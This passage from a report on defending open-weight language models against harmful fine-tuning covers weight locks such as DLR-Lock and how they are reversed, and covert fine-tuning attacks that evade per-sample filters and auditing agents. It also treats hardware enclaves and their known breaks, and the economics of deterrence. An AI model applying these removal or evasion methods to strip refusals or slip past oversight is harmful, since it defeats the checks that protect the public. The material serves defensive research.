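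Measured costs are more informative. Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned locked and unlocked models at several learning rates, using checkpointing for the locked ones. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models and models they had pre-trained themselves. The table gives the locked model's cost as a multiple of the unlocked model's.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Training text or steps | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
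| Qwen3-0.6B | Wikipedia articles | 4.8× | 109× |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Wikipedia articles | 10.0× | 189× |
| Own 8B model | Wikipedia articles | 2.4× | 40× |
| Own 8B model | Harmful answers (BeaverTails) | 1.9× | 17× |
| Own 8B model | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.9× | 15× |

For the first four rows, the third column compares how much text each model needed to reach the locked model's best loss. The last row compares how many steps each model needed to reach 90% accuracy. The running-time comparison for BeaverTails uses each model's own best loss.

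On Qwen3-0.6B, the extra computation for checkpointing raises the factor from 4.8 to 6.4, and better software could not lower it below 6.4 for the attack tested. The factor of 109 comes from unoptimized code that also runs the thin layers slowly, and a competent attacker should do better. For direct fine-tuning on this task, the true factor therefore probably lies between 6.4 and 109.

Better software helps ordinary users more than attackers. The researchers wrote a custom program that runs a chain while keeping its intermediate numbers on the processor chip. For the smallest model, this program cut the running time of a single chain to 2–7% of its unoptimized value, while standard tools cut the extra training time only to 9–39%. An attacker could write a faster training program, but it would still have to move the intermediate numbers on and off the chip or recompute them.

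On most kinds of text, the locked models never matched the best loss of the unlocked ones. The depth of the chains does not explain this. When the researchers replaced each block of their own 1.7-billion-parameter model with a single wide layer, the model leveled off at the same loss as a version with chains of 142 thin layers. Depth made each step slower but no less effective. The researchers attribute the worse loss to the difference between the new blocks and the originals. Another possibility is that the replacement blocks are less well trained, since they were trained on roughly 3 billion tokens over the two phases, while the model they imitated was trained on 140 billion.

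The sentiment task is the most relevant to an attack on refusals. The locked model learned it in as few steps as the unlocked one, probably because pre-training had already given the model the features it needed. If refusal training leaves the model's ability to answer intact, removing refusals may be similarly easy. An attack that normally takes a few dozen steps would then still take about that many, each perhaps 15 to 100 times as slow, and could finish within hours on a small model. The researchers did not test this. Their BeaverTails experiment measured the loss on harmful answers but did not establish whether the models' own answers became more harmful.

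### Getting around DLR-Lock

Sakamoto and colleagues also tried attacks designed for a locked model. One attack trained only small weights added to the attention layers. This left the chains unchanged, but gradients still had to pass through them. On Qwen3-0.6B, the attack's best loss was 2.64, compared with 2.50 for full fine-tuning of the locked model and 2.34 for the unlocked model. Without checkpointing, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. Another attack kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it over time, but this also failed to close the gap and made training less stable.

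The most serious attack undoes the lock by training ordinary feed-forward blocks to imitate the chains. The attacker can then fine-tune the recovered model with the normal amount of compute. This attack only requires running the locked model, so it avoids the memory needed to train it. In the researchers' experiments, getting a good recovered model took at least 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ needed to lock the model and about 50 times as many as a single fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving at the largest amount of compute they tried.

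Recovering the model with other web text instead of the developer's training data gave a worse result at every budget. At the largest budget, perplexity was 15.7 or 16.1 with other text, compared with 15.2 with the original data. The original data are therefore part of the developer's advantage over an attacker, although a large collection of ordinary web text was evidently a reasonable substitute.

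Reversal limits the locking factor. If the recovered model is good enough, an attack that starts with a fine-tuning run of this size never needs more than about 51 times the normal amount of compute. For a shorter attack, the ratio would be higher, but reversal would take the same amount of compute. That amount is modest for a model this small. An H100, a common data-center processor, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, reversal would take one H100 a little over five hours, not counting the time to run the locked model. One attacker could also share the unlocked copy, so that others wouldn't have to repeat the reversal.

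The researchers did not test an attack that restores only some of the blocks. They expect it to take an amount of compute between that of direct fine-tuning and full reversal, because every remaining chain would still slow the gradients. This seems reasonable for a single training step but is less certain for the whole attack, since restoring a few important blocks might remove much of the difficulty.

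DLR-Lock therefore avoids the k-th-root theorem, but its tests don't establish that every attack must take a lot of computation or time. The lock increased computation moderately for some tasks and running time by more, and a known method removes it with far less computation than pre-training the model. DLR-Lock is still a better case against the fourth premise than SpecDef, because the researchers found no way to reverse it with a single pass over the weights.

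### The price for legitimate users

DLR-Lock makes models less accurate and slower to read prompts, even for people who never fine-tune them. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, Qwen3-1.7B from 55.4% to 48.5%, and Qwen3-8B from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute these drops to the limited amount of imitation training and the mismatch between their data and Alibaba's. Their own models lost less on most tests, but scored near chance on MMLU even before locking, so those results can't be used to tell whether knowledge survives it. The locked Qwen3-8B also took 2.35 times as long as the unlocked model to read a prompt of 1,024 tokens, but only 1.22 times as long for one of 32,768.

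The burden is much greater for people who do fine-tune. SpecDef obstructs training on any data, and DLR-Lock deliberately makes training harder on every subject, so that an attacker can't avoid this by choosing a different dataset. A hospital adapting a model to its own records, or a researcher repairing a flaw in the model, faces the same obstacle as someone trying to remove the model's refusals. This sacrifices one of the main reasons to release weights, although people can still inspect the locked model and run it on their own computers.

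A more selective lock would slow only harmful training. This is possible in principle because curvature depends on the data as well as the weights. In the bound behind SpecDef, the matrices A and C include the effects of the data, and a stretched direction raises the curvature only if the data use it. Suppose harmful examples involve both u and v in the two-weight model, while harmless examples involve only v. A customer could then train at a learning rate of 0.1 and finish in 11 steps, while an attacker who trained both weights would need a tiny rate and thousands of steps.

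Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proposed this as future work in February 2026. In July, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues followed with *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. "Distribution-specific" means aimed at a particular kind of data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues classify both papers as studies of changes to curvature that preserve the model's function, with guarantees about training speed under specified assumptions about the attack.

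Those assumptions matter because of the free-choice premise. If a lock targets certain data, an attacker can look for other examples that teach the same skill without using the steep directions. An attacker who knows which directions are steep could also try to flatten them, and the k-th-root attack doesn't depend on which data the developer had in mind. Selectivity is also hardest where harmful and harmless subjects overlap. If vaccine research and weapons research use the same directions in the model, a lock that slows fine-tuning on weapons research will also slow it on vaccine research.

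## Keeping the weights out of the attacker's hands

SpecDef and DLR-Lock have to withstand an attacker who holds a complete copy of the model. A developer can avoid that situation by keeping the weights on its own servers and offering only hosted fine-tuning.

### How hosting changes the argument

The retention premise still holds when the weights are private, because a hosted model can contain as much dangerous knowledge as an open-weight one. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But without the weights, attackers can't use methods that need direct access to the model's internals, such as abliteration.

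When the developer keeps the weights and runs the fine-tuning, an attacker can choose only the data and perhaps a few settings. The developer picks the loss and the optimizer and caps the number of steps. The attacker also can't see the weights. Defenses that fail on open-weight models can work under these limits, as Booster's results in *TamperBench* suggested.

Coverage changes most, because the developer can keep defending the model after release. The developer can screen the fine-tuning data, test the tuned model and monitor its use. If a new attack gets through, the developer can close the attacker's account, withdraw the model, or add a check that applies to every customer at once.

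The fourth premise, that no change to the weights makes every attack expensive, hardly matters here because a developer that decides which training runs take place doesn't need to make training slow. The argument from asymmetry therefore doesn't apply to hosted models, although a service may still be easy to attack if its checks are poor.

Some measures taken after a model is deployed come too late to prevent certain harms. Closing an account stops a criminal who needs the model's help every day, but it doesn't take back an answer that someone has already saved. For dangerous knowledge, checks before deployment therefore matter more than checks afterward.

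Withholding a model's weights also does not fully protect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. Such flaws are harder to find by running only the closed model, whose provider can monitor and control what users do.

A developer who plans to release the weights eventually can still gain extra chances to act by hosting the model first. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which access widens gradually before the full release. They expect a developer to leave the fine-tuning data unrestricted during a trial period, because the purpose is to observe realistic misuse. Attackers then have little reason to disguise their data, though a patient one can wait for the full release.

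### Why screening each sample is not enough

Providers of hosted fine-tuning can screen every training example and reject harmful ones, but attackers can evade this filter. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used hosted fine-tuning to produce a version of GPT-4 that acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time and evaded dataset inspection, safety evaluations, and input and output filters. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that judging each training or inference sample in isolation cannot be a sufficient defense, because every sample in an attack can be harmless by itself.

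The reasoning holds for any filter of this form. Let c be a rule that accepts or rejects a single example x, and suppose the service rejects a dataset only when c rejects something in it:

reject D if c(x) = reject for some x in D

If every example in an attack could just as easily have come from an honest customer, c can stop the attack only by also rejecting honest customers. A smarter rule doesn't help, because no single example contains the evidence. Banks face the same problem when a customer splits a large cash deposit into many that are each below the reporting limit, so they have to look at the account as a whole.

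Davies and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't rule out several kinds of defense, though it doesn't show that any of them works. A developer can examine the dataset as a whole, compare the tuned model with the original, or look for patterns in one customer's requests over time. It can also change the training run or restrict who may order one.

Monitors that read a model's internal activations are a borderline case. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested one against covert attacks that use coded text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, on several fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Its accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 100% on 14 held-out test sets, some of which used kinds of code absent from its training. OpenAI's standard moderation filter flagged at most 0.2% of the coded harmful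 requests.

The probe still classifies one request at a time, but it uses how the tuned model processes the text, not just the text itself. Davies and colleagues' argument may or may not still apply. Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against the attacks Davies and colleagues describe, or against attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it. They describe its false-positive rates as low to moderate, but even a low rate produces many false alarms in a service that handles millions of requests.

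### Auditing the tuned model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a check on the whole fine-tuning job. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditor, with access to the training data, the original model and the tuned model. It could read examples, summarize the dataset, query both models, run a safety test adapted to the suspected problem, and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the service would reject jobs above some threshold.

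The test set contained eight models tuned with known attacks and five tuned on harmless data, all made with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attacks had passed ordinary content moderation. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attacks the auditor detected at each false-alarm rate.

| Auditor's tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
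|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading the data and questioning both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools except writing code | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits reviewed by a chief auditor (data and questions only) | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The headline result is 56.2% detection with 1% false alarms, or about 90 of 160 audits of attacks. It is less precise than it looks, because a 1% false-alarm rate here means one alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Letting the auditor write code raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at that threshold, but only from 59.5% to 60.1% at the next threshold, so the large jump probably reflects the scores of one or two audits of harmless models. The chief auditor, which detects about half of the attacks, is a better guide to what this method can do because its results vary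 much less across the columns.

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate makes most alarms false. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. The auditor would detect 56 of them but also flag 999 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. Such alarms can justify having a person review the job, but not closing accounts automatically. Some false alarms do have a basis, though, because harmless data such as Alpaca can weaken a model's safeguards, and the auditor sometimes detected this.

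An attacker can also try again. If each job independently has a 56.2% chance of detection, and the attacker loses an account each time a job is detected, then the attacker loses 1.3 accounts on average before one job gets through (0.562 / 0.438). This gives little protection if the service lets anyone with an email address open a new account, and a good deal more if it verifies customers' identities.

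The objection to TAR's averages also applies to the average detection rate, because an attacker will choose the attack that the auditor detects least often. The auditor detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, but the rates varied, and none of the attacks was designed with this auditor in mind. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor with misleading training examples and failed, though they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They conclude that attackers can still frequently evade the auditor.

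*CANARY* (2026) proposes a different audit of the whole model, which looks for traces of harmful training in its internal activations. The rationale is that when only 1 to 5% of the training data is malicious, the harmful behavior may not appear in the model's output during testing. Auditors using this method would not need to guess what triggers the behavior.

An attacker who gets past an audit is still worse off than one who downloads an open-weight model. The tuned model runs on the developer's servers, where other monitors can catch what the audit missed and the developer can switch the model off. A check that misses half of all attacks can therefore be useful as one of several checks, though it would be nearly worthless if one success gave the attacker a permanent copy.

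### When the weights get out

All of this depends on the developer keeping the weights private. Once someone steals or leaks them, every premise applies again as it does to an open-weight model, and the developer can no longer respond. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online within about a week.

Sharing the weights with a limited group is risky because a single leak is enough. Suppose a developer gives copies to 1,000 organizations, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

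1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With only one copy, the chance would be 0.1%. The developer's own servers may be a more attractive target than any customer's, but the developer can spend far more on guarding them.

Several proposals try to combine the two approaches by distributing weights that work only in protected hardware or for someone with a key. Casper and colleagues don't count these arrangements as open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users can't run the full model independently.

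Split deployment, a related option, puts some of the model's layers on the user's device and keeps the others on the developer's server. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models. Nobody yet knows how much harder reconstruction becomes as the model and the private share of it grow. The method also adds delay, because a language model has to pass data between the device and the server for every token it generates.

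### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor's working space that can't be read by the rest of the computer, including the operating system, or by the computer's administrators. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that enclaves use keys built into the hardware to encrypt data whenever it leaves the processor, for example on its way to memory. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD have enclaves, as does NVIDIA's H100.

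A developer could use an enclave to send a model to a customer without revealing the weights:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer's machine.
2. The processor there starts a program inside an enclave and computes a fingerprint of the program's code.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The developer's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the fingerprint matches an approved program.
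5. If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the program in the enclave can read.

Steps 2 to 4 are called remote attestation. They let a developer ship a filter that a hostile user can't simply remove. Deleting it from the program in the enclave would change the fingerprint, and the key server would withhold the key. The customer can't fine-tune the model either, unless the approved program includes fine-tuning with its own limits and checks.

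The speed penalty can be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss in throughput on H100 processors, which shrank as the inputs grew longer and the processor handled more requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and unprotected runs on the same machine with the newer B200. The loss was about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells this kind of technology, so an independent check would be useful.

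Asad and Grunseid attribute part of the overhead to a fixed amount added each time the main processor sends an operation to the GPU. A busy data center spreads that amount over many simultaneous requests. Someone who runs the model alone on one machine can't, so the people who now benefit most from downloading weights might also face the most overhead. Training a model inside enclaves is harder than running a finished one there. According to Google DeepMind's paper, it requires bigger infrastructure changes and makes models harder to debug.

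The bigger uncertainty is security. Cloud customers mostly use enclaves to protect their data from the cloud company and from other customers. Here the enclave has to protect the weights from the person who owns the machine, who can open the case, attach instruments and take as long as necessary. In 2018, Foreshadow extracted the attestation keys of Intel's SGX enclaves. In 2025, TEE.fail recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers, including some used for attestation, by watching the traffic between processor and memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

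With a genuine attestation key, an attacker can imitate an enclave and ask the developer's server for the decryption key. Intel and AMD say that their enclaves aren't meant to withstand physical attacks like TEE.fail. Manufacturers can fix particular flaws. A developer could also keep the machines in guarded buildings, but that starts to resemble hosting. Since one extraction anywhere puts the unencrypted weights into circulation, the recovery cost is whatever it takes to break the least secure machine that can get the key.

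Enclaves may be better suited to the developer's own servers, where they add protection against thieves and dishonest employees. Attackers have a much harder time getting physical access to those servers, and the developer loses nothing by hiding the weights from the machine's other software.

### Encrypted files and locked chips

Encryption without protected hardware gives much weaker protection. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an encrypted version of Safetensors, a common file format for open-weight models. It encrypts each weight matrix with its own key and encrypts those keys with a master key. A server releases the master key only to users who satisfy the developer's policy. Anyone can copy the file, but they need the master key to use it.

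CryptoTensors controls who can decrypt the weights, but once an authorized user's computer has decrypted them in ordinary software, that user has an ordinary open-weight model in memory and can copy it, fine-tune it or pass it on. The format also lets a developer include rules for the user's software to check before it loads the model, but a hostile user can replace that software. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but lacks the keys, and they leave the security of the key server to others.

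Encrypting a model's parameters has the same problem. Policy papers such as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggest this might ensure that only authorized users with a key can modify the model, but if users can read the weights to run the model, they can also change them. To let users run the model but not modify it, a key needs something outside their control to enforce that limit, such as an enclave or a special chip.

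Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, use a special chip. LLA rearranges some of a model's weights according to a secret key and puts a matching circuit, with the key, into the processor. The weights themselves can be public. As a simplified example, suppose a model computes two intermediate values, 3 and 5, and multiplies them by the weights 1 and 10. The output is

3 × 1 + 5 × 10 = 53

The developer publishes the weights in the opposite order, 10 and 1. An ordinary processor computes 3 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 35, which is wrong. A licensed processor first swaps the intermediate values to 5 and 3, so it computes the correct result, 5 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 53.

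Like SpecDef, LLA uses a pair of changes that cancel out, but it keeps one of them in the chip, so an attacker can't simply multiply the two together. The full method also mixes the intermediate values before rearranging them, so that an attacker can't restore most of the model's quality by finding a few important positions. With 7,168 key bits, the lock adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

Nobody could find a key of that length by trying every possibility, but an attacker might not need the key. The lock affects only one of the model's many blocks, and an attacker with enough data and computing power could try to train a replacement. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that LLA withstood a broad range of attacks that use a working copy of the model to search for the key. That is weaker evidence that LLA would withstand an attacker who retrains the locked block, and the data and computing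 power needed for retraining would have to be measured separately.

LLA also assumes that attackers can't read the key in the chip and can't run unauthorized models on it. The second assumption is essential for preventing misuse because most of the weights are published in usable form. Someone who could load an altered model onto a licensed chip could edit or fine-tune those weights without changing the locked block. LLA was designed mainly to prevent copying by people without a licensed chip, but a fine-tuning attacker may be a customer who has one.

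Other locks need no special circuit. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes a small set of influential weights from a model and uses them as the key. Without the key, an image classifier with 100 categories was right 1.02% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The lock survived later updates because the method changes only the removed weights. Earlier locks often failed after such updates, leaving models 76–93% accurate without the key. Anyone who has the key still has the complete weights. The tests used image classifiers and small language models.

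Clifford and Saravanan (2024) make a weaker claim in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. They tie a model to features of particular hardware, such as how long arithmetic takes, to make the model inconvenient to use on other machines. That may deter a company from using a stolen model, but a determined attacker can work around the inconvenience.

Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful for safety only in niche applications, partly because the specialized hardware would be too expensive for many developers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes parameter encryption and keys held in the GPU as promising, but notes that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-sized model.

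### Cryptography without trusted hardware

Enclaves and locked chips fail if someone extracts a secret from the hardware. Some cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust hardware by letting a computer run a model it can't read. These methods do different things, though people often mention them together.

**Homomorphic encryption** allows computation on encrypted data. A developer could publish an encrypted model, and users could run it on encrypted prompts without ever having the unencrypted weights. The output is also encrypted, so someone with the secret key has to decrypt it. In the version Casper and colleagues describe, only the developer can encrypt the inputs, so users supply the computing power but still depend on the developer for every answer.

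The main obstacle is speed. Casper and colleagues report that existing software can in practice handle models with at most tens of millions of parameters. Zhu and colleagues cite several minutes for one pass through an encrypted model with about 100 million parameters. A language model needs one pass for every token it generates, so at three minutes per pass, a 300-token answer would take 15 hours. An 8-billion-parameter model is 80 times as large and would take longer still.

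**Functional encryption** produces a readable result. The owner of a master key issues a special key for a function f, and anyone with that key can compute f from encrypted data without learning anything else about the data:

decrypt(key for f, encryption of x) = f(x)

If x is a model's weights and f is the operation of answering a permitted prompt, a user could get the answer without getting the weights. Cryptographers have reasonably efficient schemes for simple functions, such as weighted sums. But a language model needs a very long sequence of more complicated operations, and the known schemes for arbitrary functions are far from practical.

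**Program obfuscation** would require no key from the user. It scrambles a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can usefully take it apart. In 2001, cryptographers proved that the strongest form is impossible for some programs. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. In 2020, researchers showed how to build it from well-studied mathematical assumptions.

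Even the weaker form would be a strong safeguard. Suppose a model P knows dangerous biology but has a filter that never lets it out, and some program Q of the same size gives exactly the same outputs but contains no dangerous biology. Then no efficient method can tell the scrambled P from the scrambled Q. An efficient method that extracted the knowledge from the scrambled P would fail on the scrambled Q, and so would tell them apart. Therefore no efficient method can extract the knowledge, even if the attacker holds the whole scrambled program.

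This argument covers attack methods that nobody has thought of, which simulated attacks can't do. But if any prompt gets the model to reveal the knowledge, Q would have to reveal it too, and the guarantee doesn't protect that knowledge. The attacker can also still train another model on the program's outputs. Finally, the scrambled program no longer has weights that anyone can fine-tune, so it avoids the fourth premise partly by losing what makes a model open-weight.

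Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend future work on functional encryption, hardware attestation and compiling models into another form, but they don't estimate how much computation these would require. No one appears to have published measurements of functional encryption or general obfuscation on a large language model. Figures for homomorphic encryption can't be used instead, because the methods do different things. For now, the cryptographic proposals show that protection against people who hold the whole program isn't absurd in principle, but nothing suggests that it will soon be practical.

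### What users give up

People download weights for different reasons, and each arrangement serves only some of them. The table assumes that the protection works as intended.

| Arrangement | Run it on one's own machines | Study the weights | Fine-tune freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | No | No | Within the developer's limits |
| Enclave | Yes, on approved processors | No | Only as the approved program allows |
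| Encrypted file | Yes, with the key | Yes, with the key | Yes, with the key |
| Logic-locked chip | Yes, on licensed chips | Partly | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | Only with the developer's help | No | No |
| Obfuscated program | Yes | No | No |

Enclaves preserve more of the benefits of open weights than hosting does. A hospital could keep patient records on its own machines while using a model whose weights it can't read. But it couldn't adapt the model without permission, and outside researchers couldn't study how the model works. Most of the experiments that exposed weak unlearning methods required changing the weights or reading internal activations. A developer could give selected researchers that access, but the developer would then be deciding who examines its claims.

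Keeping customers independent of the developer is harder. If the program in an enclave has to renew its key every day, the developer can withdraw a dangerous model within a day, but it can also cut off customers for commercial reasons, and the model stops working when the connection fails. If the key lasts a year, customers can rely on the model for that long, but an attacker who has found a prompt that gets past its filters can also keep using it until the key expires.

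## What a defense that only raises costs is worth

Hosted models and enclaves avoid the need for weights that resist fine-tuning attacks, but people can't do everything with them that they can do with an open-weight model. A developer who releases weights has to rely on defenses that a rich, expert attacker can probably defeat. Even if this never changes, a defense might still stop attackers with less money or skill and keep honest users from removing safeguards by accident.

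### From "start from scratch" to "sufficiently onerous"

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, made an early case for raising the attacker's costs. They reviewed the other ways to prevent misuse and found that most fail once the weights are in circulation. Criminals can ignore licenses in countries that won't enforce them. Export controls on processors can limit pre-training, which needs a lot of specialized hardware, but not fine-tuning, which runs on ordinary machines. They concluded that the weights themselves should be as harmless as possible, as a last line of defense.

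"Self-Destructing Models" proposed making harmful fine-tuning so expensive that an attacker would rather start from scratch. A developer could make the model need more examples of the harmful task, which raises the cost of data, or more training steps, which raises the cost of computing. This goal is about as ambitious as a defense can have, because an attacker never has to spend more than starting from scratch would cost. The paper tested the idea on a much smaller scale, with a method that largely stopped a small language model from learning to identify people's gender without preventing it from learning to classify their professions.

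Casper and colleagues, who include Henderson, set a lower standard for defenses. They believe that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so practical defenses can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They add that nobody yet knows whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

Both papers also give a political reason to attempt partial protection. Henderson and colleagues warn that regulators may restrict open releases altogether if people regularly adapt open models for harmful purposes. Partial protection could therefore help preserve the benefits of open weights if it reduces actual harm.

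### Accidents and attackers

A defense can be useful in the safety regime that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues describe, where the worry is accidents, even if it is almost worthless in the security regime, where the worry is attackers.

A defense that sometimes fails is more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Suppose 10,000 companies fine-tune a model on harmless data, and 3,000 of them would weaken its safeguards without noticing. A defense that works nine times in ten would prevent 2,700 of these accidents, and the companies it protects wouldn't try again. An attacker facing the same odds can keep trying after each failure.

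CRL showed the same pattern in *TamperBench*, where it reduced only accidental damage. Preventing accidents is particularly useful for open-weight models because, as Casper and colleagues explain, these models are often modified and redistributed several times. A company that accidentally weakens a model may pass it on to people who never learn that it was weakened.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest two other uses in the safety regime. A defense could make it harder for a model to pick up unsafe behavior when its training happens to reward it, and it could help a developer show that it acted responsibly and avoid liability. But their own method, SpecDef, isn't well suited to ordinary customers, because it prevents accidents by blocking all fine-tuning.

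In the security regime, they write, even a defense that forces attackers to spend a lot on training "only deters low-skilled and low-resourced attackers". It would not stop a state that wanted to build weapons. How much this limitation matters depends on who the attackers are and what they could do without the model.

### A thousand would-be misusers

To see what deterrence might achieve, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a newly released model. A special defense raises the cost of recovering a harmful and capable model from $20 to $2,000.

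| Most they can spend | People | Can attack at $20 | Can attack at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 to $199 | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| $200 to $1,999 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $2,000 to $19,999 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| $20,000 or more | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 150 |

The defense deters 750 of the 900 people (83%) who could otherwise have attacked. A hundredfold increase is within the range of running times that Sakamoto and colleagues measured for DLR-Lock, although an attacker with better software would face a smaller increase.

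The result depends on people's budgets. If all 1,000 could spend at least $5,000, the same hundredfold increase would deter nobody. With the original budgets, raising the cost from $20 to $200 would deter 450 people, so the first tenfold increase deters more people than the second. Money here also represents skill and time. A defense that takes an expert a month to break may keep out many people who could easily afford the computing.

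The number of people deterred isn't the same as the amount of harm prevented. Suppose that the model lets each person in the $20 to $199 group cause one unit of harm on average, and that the figures for the three richer groups are 2, 10 and 100 units. Without the defense, the total is

450 × 1 + 300 × 2 + 120 × 10 + 30 × 100 = 5,250

With the defense, the last two terms remain and add up to 4,200, so deterring 83% of the attackers prevents only 20% of the harm.

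But rich attackers may gain less from the model, since they can hire experts or use other tools. If the model adds only 3 units for each person in the second-richest group and 5 for each in the richest, the total falls from 1,560 to 510, and the defense prevents about two thirds of the harm. Raising costs is therefore most valuable when the main danger is that a model gives novices abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and less valuable when the main danger is that it makes well-funded groups more effective.

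### When someone shares the unlocked model

This calculation assumes that everyone has to break the defense for themselves. But if any of the 150 people who can afford the attack publishes the result, everyone else pays only for a download. All 1,000 people then have the harmful model, including the 100 who couldn't have paid $20. The group may not even need someone who can afford the attack alone, because a hundred people with $20 each can pool $2,000.

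Deterrence then becomes delay. Suppose n people can unlock the model, and each is equally likely to publish it at any time, at a rate of r per month. The average wait until the first publication is

1 / (n × r) months

The table uses the invented budgets from before and 30-day months.

| Recovery cost | People who can unlock the model | Average wait at r = 1% | Average wait at r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
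| $20 | 900 | 3 days | 33 days |
| $2,000 | 150 | 20 days | 200 days |
| $20,000 | 30 | 100 days | 1,000 days |

At the 1% rate, the 750 people the defense deterred wait only 20 days on average for someone to publish an unlocked copy. A higher cost still helps, because it leaves fewer people who could publish one. But the delay depends just as much on how willing those people are to share, which the developer can't control.

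People readily share models that no longer refuse requests. Many users want such a model for harmless reasons, and someone who publishes one may see it as a public service. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Platforms such as Hugging Face can remove models that break their rules but struggle to identify them reliably.

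Altered versions can also appear quickly, as happened with Llama 2. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and in February the search company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China. Perplexity was removing political censorship rather than protection against misuse, but the process is much the same. These cases show that people are willing to share altered models, but neither Llama 2 nor R1 had strong tamper resistance, so they don't show how long a defended model would last.

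Attackers are probably less likely to share a model when what they have unlocked is knowledge of weapons. A group planning an attack gains little by publishing its model and risks attracting attention. A state has even less reason to publish one. The 0.1% column may therefore be more realistic for dangerous biology than for refusals, though both rates are guesses.

A defense that blocks all fine-tuning also gives honest users a reason to remove it. Suppose 1,000 legitimate developers could afford to unlock the model, and each published an unlocked copy at the same rate as each of the 150 attackers, 1% per month. The average wait for the first published copy would fall from 20 days to less than 3. Sakamoto and colleagues expect that someone with one task and a modest budget would fine-tune the locked model directly. Someone with more money and several tasks would do better to remove the lock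 once and then fine-tune at the normal price. A legitimate company with many products fits the second description, and its unlocked copy would be just as useful to an attacker.

### What the delay buys

Tamper resistance delays attackers only until somebody publishes an unlocked copy of the model or an equally capable, unprotected model becomes available. It therefore shares a problem that Henderson and colleagues raised for restrictions on access, which work only if every developer of similarly capable models agrees to them.

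One can estimate the second date from how far open models trail closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 of 6 to 12 months. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated about four months. If a developer released an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones, attackers could therefore expect an unprotected model of similar ability about four months later. Most open-weight developers aren't that far ahead, so equally capable unprotected models may appear within weeks of their releases, or may already exist.

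In the example, this limit makes almost no difference to the 20-day delay but shortens the 200-day one considerably. If an unprotected rival appears after 120 days, the defense protects for about 90 days on average, because an unlocked copy will sometimes appear first. Raising the recovery cost to $20,000, for an average wait of 1,000 days, would increase the average protection to only about 113 days.

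The value of 20 or 90 days depends on what people do with them. A software company might use 20 days to fix flaws that the new model is good at finding, but 20 days would add little to a program for making vaccines, which takes far longer. The lag between closed and open models already gives some warning, since dangerous abilities that appear first in closed models show what downloadable models will be able to do a few months later. Tamper resistance can extend that warning, but only if the developers of all comparable open models use it, because attackers will choose the least protected one.

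### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss test

The availability of other models also affects whether a release is dangerous in the first place. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do:

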